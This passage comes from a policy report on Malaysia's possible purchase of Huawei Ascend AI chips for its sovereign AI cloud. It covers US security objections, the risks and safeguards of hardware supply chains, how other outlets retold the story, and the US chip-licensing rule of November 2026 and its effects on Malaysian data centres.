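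| Telekom Malaysia uses Huawei technology in its cloud and Nvidia chips for AI | Stated as fact | The company's own documents |
| US officials worry about intelligence passing through Huawei hardware | Unnamed people | None |
| Some US officials think American firms had too little chance to compete | Unnamed people | None |
| Untrusted suppliers threaten national security | State Department spokesperson | Official statement, but general |
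| Malaysia sees the choice as purely commercial | One unnamed person | None |
| Malaysian security officials will visit Washington in September | Unnamed people | None |
| Malaysia is discussing another tender | Unnamed people | None |
| Anwar objects to the Cloud Act | His remarks to students in April | Other public speeches |

Bloomberg uses the word "leaning" in its opening sentence, which cites no source. The next sentence cites the unnamed people and uses the weaker phrase "seriously evaluating". A government can seriously evaluate a product and still prefer another, so it is unclear whether the sources described a preference or the reporters inferred one.

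The Prime Minister's Office, the Ministry of Digital, Huawei, Telekom Malaysia, Nvidia and AMD did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment. Bloomberg did not mention contacting the regulator MCMC or the Ministry of Communications, which are responsible for the project. *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian translation of the story, kept a link from the 2 billion ringgit project to a Ministry of Digital press release about the budget, so the reporters may have asked the wrong ministry.

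The report is still fairly good evidence that an evaluation was under way. One US official answered a question about the administration's discussions with Malaysia without disputing that they were happening. Bloomberg had also been right about the retraction in May 2025, and MITI's statement the next day supported its account. The report is weaker evidence of how close Malaysia was to buying. People inside a government can mistake their own department's preference for a decision, and some of them may have wanted to influence the outcome. American officials who opposed the purchase could have used the story to pressure Malaysia, and Malaysian officials could have used it to get a better offer from Nvidia.

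Bloomberg also reported that the US had "privately lambasted" Malaysia in 2025 over a similar issue, but did not say whether this happened before or after Teo's office withdrew her remarks. Some Trump officials took Malaysia's retreat as proof that the Ascend warning worked. If so, the effect lasted at most 16 months, since Malaysia was now considering a chip named in the warning.

### Washington's objections

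The State Department spokesperson told Bloomberg that untrusted suppliers can be "manipulated, disrupted or controlled by authoritarian regimes", without naming China or Huawei. The spokesperson also called Malaysia an important partner and pointed to the 2025 trade agreement. The mention of the agreement was probably a diplomatic reminder, because the agreement was not in force and its clause on suppliers requires only consultation.

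In private, US officials were more specific, telling their Malaysian counterparts that they worried about Huawei hardware handling intelligence, including sensitive information from foreign governments. A government that shares intelligence normally expects to control who else sees it. If Malaysia loaded a foreign report onto a Huawei system, the country that supplied the report would bear part of the risk without having a say in the purchase.

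Bloomberg did not name those governments, but the United States is probably not the only one with doubts. Malaysia has a defence arrangement with Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore, and both Britain and Australia have barred Huawei from their 5G networks. Malaysia could lose access to some intelligence even if Huawei never handled it.

The complaint about the tender is harder to judge without knowing whether the tender covered chips. If it was only for an operator, Nvidia and AMD would not normally have bid. If it also covered hardware, American chip makers have a stronger complaint. Even a fair tender would not resolve Washington's security concerns, because Huawei might win it.

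When Bloomberg asked about the talks, a US official called American technology unmatched and its export a top priority. Malaysian officials could reasonably suspect that the security warnings were also meant to help American companies. The warnings could still be correct, but that depends partly on technical details that neither government has discussed in public.

### What Huawei could reach in a Malaysian data centre

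An AI chip has no internet connection of its own. It exchanges data with its server and with other chips in the cluster. A hidden function could copy a document while the chip was processing it, but Huawei or Chinese intelligence would also need a way to get the copy out of the building.

How much of the system Huawei supplies therefore matters more than whether it makes the accelerators. In a CloudMatrix 384, Huawei also makes the CPUs and the switches. The driver that controls the accelerators has deep access to the server's operating system. Servers also usually contain a small management controller that lets staff restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely, so anyone who took over the controller could take over the server.

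| Route | Possible harm | Safeguard | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote maintenance | Huawei staff or an intruder copies data | Allow no outside connection | Repairs take longer |
| Diagnostic files sent to Huawei | Files contain pieces of government documents | Keep them in Malaysia or remove the data | Huawei has less information for finding faults |
| Software updates | An update contains hidden code | Test it on a separate machine first | Well-hidden code can pass the tests |
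| Engineers and returned parts | Somebody takes a storage drive out | Escort visitors and destroy old drives on site | A Malaysian insider could still steal data |
| A hidden trigger in the chip or its built-in software | The system fails on a chosen date | Keep a backup system from another maker | The backup costs money |

An isolated network protects data well but does little against sabotage, because code already inside the system could shut it down on a set date or gradually slow it down without any outside signal.

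Outgoing traffic deserves particular attention. In 2018, Le Monde reported that servers at the African Union's headquarters in Ethiopia had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China had paid for the building and Huawei had helped equip it. Technicians reportedly noticed that the network was busiest between midnight and 2 a.m., when the offices were almost empty. China denied the report, and Huawei denied any part in a theft. If the story is true, ordinary traffic monitoring could have exposed the transfers much sooner. Telekom Malaysia would be wise to buy its monitoring equipment from a company other than Huawei.

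Inspection can't prove that a system is safe, because an accelerator has billions of transistors and testers cannot try every combination of inputs that might set off a hidden function. For years Huawei ran a centre in Britain where staff examined the company's telecoms equipment and source code for security flaws. In 2019 the centre's oversight board, chaired by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it could give only limited assurance about the long-term security risks. The board described poor engineering, and British cyber officials did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects, but an attacker can exploit an accidental flaw as easily as a deliberate one.

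American chips need many of the same safeguards. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which the company denied.

A small classified system would be the easiest to protect. Malaysian staff could run it on an isolated network, load updates by hand and keep Huawei's engineers away from real data. A cloud that serves every ministry would be much harder to protect because it needs thousands of outside connections and frequent updates. Malaysia could answer the most specific American objection by keeping intelligence from foreign partners on a separate system with no Huawei equipment, but those partners might still doubt that nobody would copy their reports to the Huawei system.

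### "Purely commercial"

One person familiar with conversations in Anwar's administration told Bloomberg that the government regarded any decision on the chips as purely commercial. This is hard to accept at face value, because Anwar has justified the project on grounds of national security and foreign law, and an ordinary commercial purchase would not require the national security council to travel to Washington.

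However, the description lets Malaysia choose Huawei without appearing to side with China, or reject Huawei without citing the US warning. Citing the warning could bring legal trouble in China. The person may only have meant that Malaysia would choose by price and quality and did not want to take sides.

To decide on commercial grounds, Malaysia would have to assess the total cost over the life of the system, delivery dates, and performance on the models ministries want to use. Bloomberg's sources gave no figures for any of these.

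Malaysian security officials were due in Washington later in September to discuss the Huawei question. Bloomberg did not report their names, the exact date or any other agenda items. By sending security officials, Malaysia showed it was willing to discuss Washington's concerns, but it did not promise to change its plans.

### A second tender

The government was also discussing another tender, which would let companies like Nvidia compete more directly for the contract. Bloomberg did not report whether Telekom Malaysia would remain the operator and just choose a chip supplier, or whether the whole project would reopen, which could also bring back American cloud companies.

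A second tender might be a way to bargain. A credible Huawei offer could help Malaysia get lower prices from Nvidia, quicker access to American chips or better treatment in the tariff talks. Channel Insider's *Huawei Bids for Egypt AI Data Center as US Weighs Counteroffer* (2026) made a similar point about Egypt, where an American counterbid would give the government competing offers. The evaluation could still be genuine, since the threat would work only if Malaysia were willing to buy from Huawei, or at least looked willing.

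A real competition is also plausible, since Telekom Malaysia already knows how to run Nvidia chips. But Malaysia would need to write specifications that both suppliers could meet. Requiring CUDA, Nvidia's software, would exclude Huawei, and requiring a supplier beyond the reach of US export controls would exclude Nvidia. How Malaysia weighted price, electricity and security could also decide the result before anyone bid.

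The tender might instead be a way to delay. As long as it was under discussion, Malaysia did not have to refuse either Huawei or Washington. But delay would hold up a project that Anwar had funded in the 2026 budget, and Huawei's chips were getting more expensive.

Malaysia seems most likely to have discussed a second tender mainly as a way to bargain. The reports of it came just before the Washington visit, and discussing a tender required very little of Malaysia. A published notice with neutral specifications and a deadline would have been much better evidence of a real competition. There was no such notice in September, so Malaysia could still have dropped the idea without embarrassment.

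### How other outlets retold the story

Within three days, outlets in several languages had repeated the report, and some made it sound more definite. The headline of Sing Tao Daily's *馬來西亞將採用華為晶片為自主AI項目硬件 無視美國警告* (2026) says that Malaysia "will adopt" Huawei chips and is ignoring the US warning, but the article says only that Malaysia is leaning that way. The headline of Sina's *33亿国家级AI系统，马来西亚想买昇腾910C！* (2026) says that Malaysia "wants to buy" the 910C, though the article's summary describes an evaluation.

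*Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*, published by the trade publication Telecompaper, makes a smaller but still important change to Bloomberg's report. Bloomberg had written that a purchase would mark the first known instance of a foreign government choosing Chinese accelerators. Telecompaper wrote that Malaysia was considering the chips, "marking the first known instance", as if Malaysia had already chosen them.

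Prime, a Russian business news agency, said in its headline that Malaysia may be the first to switch from American to Chinese AI chips. Its article text accurately kept Bloomberg's "if", "known" and "officially". The Chinese service of Sputnik, part of the same Russian state media group, was less careful. Sputnik's *媒体：马来西亚或将成为首个使用华为AI芯片而非美国芯片的国家* (2026) kept "may" but dropped "known", so it presented Malaysia as possibly the first country to do this, rather than the first publicly known to do so.

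Malaysian outlets mostly preserved the uncertainty in Bloomberg's report but changed or added some causes. SAYS's *Malaysia Could Become First Country To Choose HUAWEI AI Chips* says US officials raised security concerns "after" Malaysia selected Telekom Malaysia, which suggests they were worried about the operator, while Bloomberg's sources described a worry about Huawei hardware. Kannan (2026), in *Malaysia Reportedly Eyeing Huawei Chips for RM2 Billion Sovereign AI Push*, wrote that Teo's office withdrew her remarks in 2025 "following US pushback". That may be right, but Bloomberg reported only that the office gave no explanation.

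TNW said that it had not verified the story and that Malaysia had not decided. But it overstated the government's position by writing that the government was "not distancing itself" this time and that its direction was "on the record", when the government had said nothing. Wang was more accurate, reporting only that an evaluation was taking place.

All of these articles go back to Bloomberg, so none of them independently confirms the evaluation. Prime also reports that DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 of Huawei's most powerful accelerators in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. An order of 7,500 chips for Malaysia would be less than 5% of that. Deccan Chronicle's copy doesn't mention the DeepSeek plan, perhaps because Prime worked from another version of the story.

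### Would Malaysia be the first?

In May 2025, Wccftech had already called Malaysia the first nation outside China to deploy Ascend chips. TrendForce's *Malaysia Unveils Region’s First Full-Stack AI Infrastructure, Reportedly Powered by Huawei’s Ascend* (2025) described the same project as the first national deployment of DeepSeek's model outside China. The project was Skyvast's, and the government disowned it that week. Even if Skyvast's server worked, it would be a private deployment, not a government purchase.

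Several other countries have moved toward Chinese AI chips, but none is a clear earlier case:

| Country | What happened | Why it does not disprove the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Huawei bid for government data centres in 2026 | No known award to Huawei |
| Russia | Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, already uses some Chinese chips and wants more | A bank, with little access to American chips |
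| Algeria | A ministry agreed in April 2026 to work with Huawei on acquiring AI computing equipment | No reported purchase |
| Kazakhstan | A university institute praised Huawei's Ascend infrastructure | No evidence of a government order |

Russia comes closest. Tom's Hardware reports that Sberbank runs its AI on stockpiled Western processors, Chinese alternatives and Russian hardware. According to www1.ru's *Sber wants to buy Chinese processors for "GigaChat"* (2026), the bank wanted Chinese processors for its GigaChat model, but in May 2026 it was unclear whether talks between the Russian and Chinese leaders would lead to deliveries. Neither outlet says which Chinese chips Sberbank already had. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to Russia, so Sberbank could hardly choose between Chinese and American chips as Malaysia could.

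The Algerian agreement predates the Malaysian report and involves a ministry. According to AlgeriaTech's *A Cooperation Shift From Telecom Vendor to AI Supply Chain Partner*, Algerian researchers had relied on Nvidia processors in a single computing centre, and US controls made it hard to buy more. If Algeria has since bought Ascend chips without announcing it, Malaysia would not be first. In Kazakhstan, an official of a university AI institute said that Huawei's Ascend infrastructure provided the "digital soil" for the country's AI, according to ISSAI (2026), but praise given at a Huawei event is poor evidence of a deployment.

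Huawei's own plans also suggest that it had little AI chip business abroad. *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026) reported in June that the company was still studying whether to use its newest Ascend chips in its Latin American cloud services. The head of that business gave no timetable. According to Channel Insider, Bloomberg wrote in August that the Egyptian project, if completed, would be the first publicly confirmed export of Ascend chips.

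Bloomberg's claim is therefore accurate with all its qualifications. Malaysia *would* be the first *known* case of a foreign government *officially* choosing Chinese accelerators over American ones. The shorter claim that Malaysia is the first country to use Huawei's AI chips was wrong in September 2026 because Malaysia had not bought any for the project. The word "known" is also necessary because governments rarely publish what they buy for military and intelligence work.

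"Switch" is even less accurate, because the sovereign AI cloud is a new system with no American chips to replace. No report suggests that Telekom Malaysia plans to remove the Nvidia chips from its existing AI service, or that the government wants private data centres to give up theirs. Buying the 910C would add a Chinese system in a country whose AI data centres depend heavily on American companies.

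## New US chip licences and Malaysia's response, October to December 2026

On 19 November 2026, the United States began requiring licences for sales of advanced Nvidia chips to Malaysian companies, which made Malaysia's dependence on American chips a more immediate problem. The Malaysian government had still not announced who would supply the sovereign AI cloud.

### After the September report

A news search on 6 December 2026 found no announcement of a supplier, so the position was still as Wang described it on 8 September. It is unclear whether Malaysian security officials made their planned trip to Washington, or whether the second tender opened. Governments often keep security purchases quiet, so the lack of news is weak evidence that nothing happened.

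Communications Minister Fahmi Fadzil discussed the project on 14 October in a Bernama TV interview about the 2027 budget. According to Astro Awani's *Awan AI Berdaulat, Internet lebih luas pacu kedaulatan digital negara*, he said the government was building the cloud and that MCMC and his ministry would run it. He presented it as protection for classified information, which foreign laws might expose if the government kept it on a public cloud.

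This is close to the narrow purpose Anwar described in April, before he added personal data in July. But Fahmi was explaining why the government wanted the cloud, and he did not rule out other uses.

The article mentions no chip supplier, and its only budget figure is 5 billion ringgit for JENDELA, a programme to extend internet coverage. It is unclear whether the 2027 budget added anything to the cloud's original 2 billion ringgit.

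In November Malaysia and the United States announced that they intended to cooperate on the cloud. This is the best public evidence that the two governments were still discussing the project after September. It also makes it less likely that Malaysia had settled on Huawei, since Washington is unlikely to have offered help with a system built on chips it had warned against. The announcement did not commit Malaysia to buying American chips.

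### The Megaspeed inquiry

Malaysia was also dealing with a new case of suspected chip diversion. US officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cited reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, with some of the chips possibly going to China. The reported total is about 24 times the budget of the sovereign AI cloud. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, reported that Megaspeed was also building a large data centre in Kota Tinggi, Johor.

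On 13 November MITI said it had never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix. Speedmatrix was a tenant in Malaysian data centres, and the ministry said any official visits there were routine monitoring and did not mean it had approved the company. MITI was working with customs to find out whether the companies had sent any imported chips on to other countries (AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026)).

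Deputy trade minister Sim Tze Tzin told parliament on 19 November that local authorities would carry out the review under Malaysian law, according to *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026). MITI had promised to work with Singapore and the United States on safeguards but reach its own conclusions. It did not accuse either company of an offence.

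Malaysia's rules make such cases hard to investigate. Speedmatrix brought in its own servers and chips, and importing AI chips requires no permit. Under the 2025 rule, companies need a permit only when high-performance American chips leave Malaysia or pass through it, and smugglers are unlikely to apply for one. Investigators may therefore have to compare customs records with the machines still in the data centres.

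In the same statement, MITI said Malaysia did not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it expected companies doing international business to take them into account. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 trade agreement, in which Malaysia promised to align with all unilateral US export controls. MITI evidently did not treat that unratified promise as binding.

MITI's position suggests that Malaysian authorities would not punish Telekom Malaysia merely for ignoring the US warning about Huawei's Ascend chips, but would expect the company to consider the warning before buying any.

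### What the November rule requires

BIS issued the new rule on 16 November as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Malaysia may therefore need to persuade officials outside BIS if it wants the rule changed.

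The rule came out as President Trump was leaving to meet Xi Jinping. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was under pressure after reports that his department had ignored chip smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). These circumstances explain the timing better than Malaysia's interest in Huawei does, especially since the rule treats four other countries the same way.

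Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS chose these countries because they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement also covers shipments from third countries and transfers within each of the five. It does not apply to chips for companies based in the United States or with an American ultimate parent, as long as the supplier meets reporting requirements. According to Stan, the reports are monthly.

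This was a large change for Malaysian buyers. Under its May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) was not enforcing destination-based licence requirements against buyers like Telekom Malaysia, which has no parent company in China or another restricted country.

BIS can add more countries to the list. It also threatened consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system. Import restrictions could cost Malaysia far more than losing some AI chips.

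**Computing power for Chinese companies.** Before November, US controls did not stop a data centre in Malaysia from renting out its chips to a Chinese company. BIS had held since 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

The new rule restricts the chips used to provide the service. A supplier needs a licence to supply them if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries elsewhere. If a data centre starts such a service after receiving its chips, the owner, operator or other party making the transfer needs a licence. BIS will review these applications case by case.

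The limit works out at a fairly small number of current chips, using the TPP figures given earlier for each model:

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,800 | About 760 |
| B200 | 40,000 | 300 |
| B300 | 60,000 | 200 |

Three hundred B200s would fill just over four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. If they sustained 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, they would take about 386 days to train a model that needs 10²⁵ operations. A Chinese company that stayed below the limit could still run many trained models, but it would struggle to train a large one.

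Splitting the chips between buildings would not necessarily help because, according to Morrison Foerster, data centres count together if their operators network them to share work and data as a single system. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. ByteDance might therefore keep running TikTok's recommendations on Nvidia chips in Johor but no longer have access to enough of them to train large language models.

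Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS gave this period only to these data centres, although Johnson reported that it also applied to companies with pending chip sales. New shipments to Malaysia needed a licence from 19 November, with a conditional 30-day allowance for chips already on their way.

**Chip design and packaging.** Factories and packaging companies have to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise. BIS has now given them fewer ways to do so when the designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. This could slow Malaysian companies trying to move into advanced chip design and may mean more checks for the country's large packaging industry.

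BIS finally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. The repeal did little to help Malaysian buyers, because BIS had never enforced the rule's quotas and was now imposing a new licence requirement.

### Could Telekom Malaysia still get Nvidia chips?

Telekom Malaysia is a Malaysian company with no American parent, so it does not qualify for the exemption. If it ordered H200s, B200s or B300s for the sovereign AI cloud, its supplier would need a licence, even if the cloud served only Malaysian ministries.

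| Source of the Nvidia chips | Licence needed? | Difficulty for Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Telekom Malaysia orders new chips | Yes | BIS could delay or refuse the order |
| Telekom Malaysia buys chips from another company in Malaysia | Yes | The rule covers transfers within the country |
| An American cloud company installs its own chips | No, if the supplier files its reports | American courts could demand the data |
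| Telekom Malaysia uses chips it already owns | Unclear | It may not have enough for both the government and its existing customers |

The last case is unclear because US export rules can treat a change in a chip's use or user as a transfer, even if the chip stays where it is. Telekom Malaysia would need legal advice before turning over chips from its commercial service to the government.

Under the exemption, Microsoft or Amazon can receive Nvidia chips in Malaysia without a licence, while Telekom Malaysia has to wait for American permission to buy them. This favours the arrangement Anwar most wants to avoid, an American operator subject to the Cloud Act.

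Refusal is far from certain. BIS promises case-by-case review for data centres serving Chinese companies in its summary of the rule, but gives no standard for ordinary sales to Malaysia. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that BIS had already dropped its presumption of denial for some exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000, including the H200, and agreed to consider applications individually. It would be odd for BIS to treat a Malaysian government system more harshly than a buyer in China, although the newer B200 and B300 are well above that threshold.

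Telekom Malaysia would have a good case for a licence. The chips would sit in a guarded government facility, where diversion would be difficult, and the US government wants to sell American AI technology abroad. However, BIS has named Malaysia as a diversion risk, the Megaspeed inquiry is unfinished, and Telekom Malaysia already uses Huawei software. BIS would probably approve a modest order, perhaps on condition that Huawei staff had no access to the system.

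The 12 million TPP limit should not affect a cloud used only by Malaysian ministries. It could matter if Telekom Malaysia connected the government system to a commercial cloud with large Chinese customers, which is another reason to keep the two separate.

### What changes for Ascend users

BIS did not mention Huawei or Ascend when it announced the rule. The May 2025 warning and its main legal basis, the prohibition on dealing in goods involved in an export violation, still stand, so the rule did not reduce the legal risk of buying a 910C.

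Morrison Foerster points out that when BIS repealed most of the old Diffusion Rule, it kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Foreign-made chips that meet the rule's other conditions can therefore fall under US jurisdiction wherever they are going, which could have mattered for Malaysia.

The new licence requirement may give BIS a second argument against a purchase. It covers advanced chips under US jurisdiction, whoever designed them. If BIS is right that the 910C is under that jurisdiction, shipping one from China to Malaysia would seem to need a separate licence. BIS could then object to the delivery without showing that anyone broke the rules when making the chip. BIS would still need evidence that the manufacturer used American technology or equipment.

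This reading follows from the rules taken together, but BIS has not publicly applied it to Ascend. Telekom Malaysia's lawyers would still have to consider it, because a buyer who knew that a delivery lacked a required licence could face penalties for that alone.

### Does the rule help Huawei or Washington?

It probably does both, but it helps Washington more in the short term.

The rule strengthens Huawei's best argument, which has always been security of supply. The rule was Washington's third change of policy on chips for Malaysia in less than two years. A government planning a system for ten years could reasonably want a supplier that doesn't depend on the next change in American policy. Malaysia requires no import permit for AI chips, so Huawei's deliveries would face no equivalent barrier there.

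But Huawei's chips have also become harder to get, because the rule is pushing Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers. Choosing Huawei now also carries a more immediate risk, because BIS could delay the licences that Telekom Malaysia needs to expand its Nvidia-based service. Other Malaysian data centre companies would worry that the government's purchase might affect their applications too.

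Washington's leverage is limited, however, because refusing to license chips for the sovereign AI cloud before Malaysia had chosen a supplier would give Malaysia a strong reason to buy from Huawei. Offering quick approval for an Nvidia system would serve Washington better, particularly if BIS made clear that a Huawei purchase would put later licences at risk. Malaysia can also bargain, by asking for approval of the full order, including spares, before it gives up the Huawei option.

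### Malaysia's response to the rule

On 18 November, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani asked the United States to explain the rule, including its licence requirements and how it affected data centres that provide services to third parties. Malaysian officials were in contact with the US embassy and trade representatives, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

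Johari promised to inform all 117 approved data centre projects once Washington had officially communicated the requirements. It is unclear whether the ministry has done so. The rule was due to take effect the day after his promise, so operators with chips on order could not wait for the ministry's notice.

He also said that operators who wanted American GPUs would have to comply with US regulations. This was compatible with MITI's statement five days earlier, because Malaysia was not offering to enforce those regulations itself. The position was practical, since an operator that ignored the US rules could lose its chip supply regardless of Malaysian law.

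The same reasoning applies less clearly to Ascend chips. A company that buys only from Huawei doesn't need American approval to keep receiving chips, but Telekom Malaysia also uses Nvidia hardware, so it has to consider both suppliers.

### How much could the rule slow the data centre boom?

Garekar wrote that the rule could "snuff out" South-east Asia's data centre boom. Analysts cited in CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) warned only that closer scrutiny could slow Malaysia's growth. The milder forecast seems more likely for Malaysia, because American companies account for much of its AI data centre growth and can still import chips without a licence.

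The rule's effects will vary widely between operators. An industry source in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) expected it to disrupt American cloud companies least. Thai and other non-American operators would pay more and wait longer for chips, and would have to check who owned their customers and whether those customers were passing access on to others. Chinese cloud providers might turn to Chinese chips. The source was talking about Thailand, but the rule also applies to Malaysia.

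Data centres that depend on Chinese tenants are the most exposed. They could lose customers even if their own chip licences were granted, and unused capacity would make it harder to recover construction costs. Much of Malaysia's data centre investment has been approved but not yet made, so the damage may first appear as projects never being built. Data centres that do not use advanced AI chips should be largely unaffected.

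Okun and Viterale (2026), in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, were more concerned about the political effect, arguing that companies in Singapore and Malaysia were finding it harder to belong to both the American and Chinese technology systems. That fits Telekom Malaysia well, which has an Nvidia computing service and Huawei cloud software. The company could also lose business if customers who want the latest Nvidia chips move to American cloud providers, as the Thai source expected some to do.
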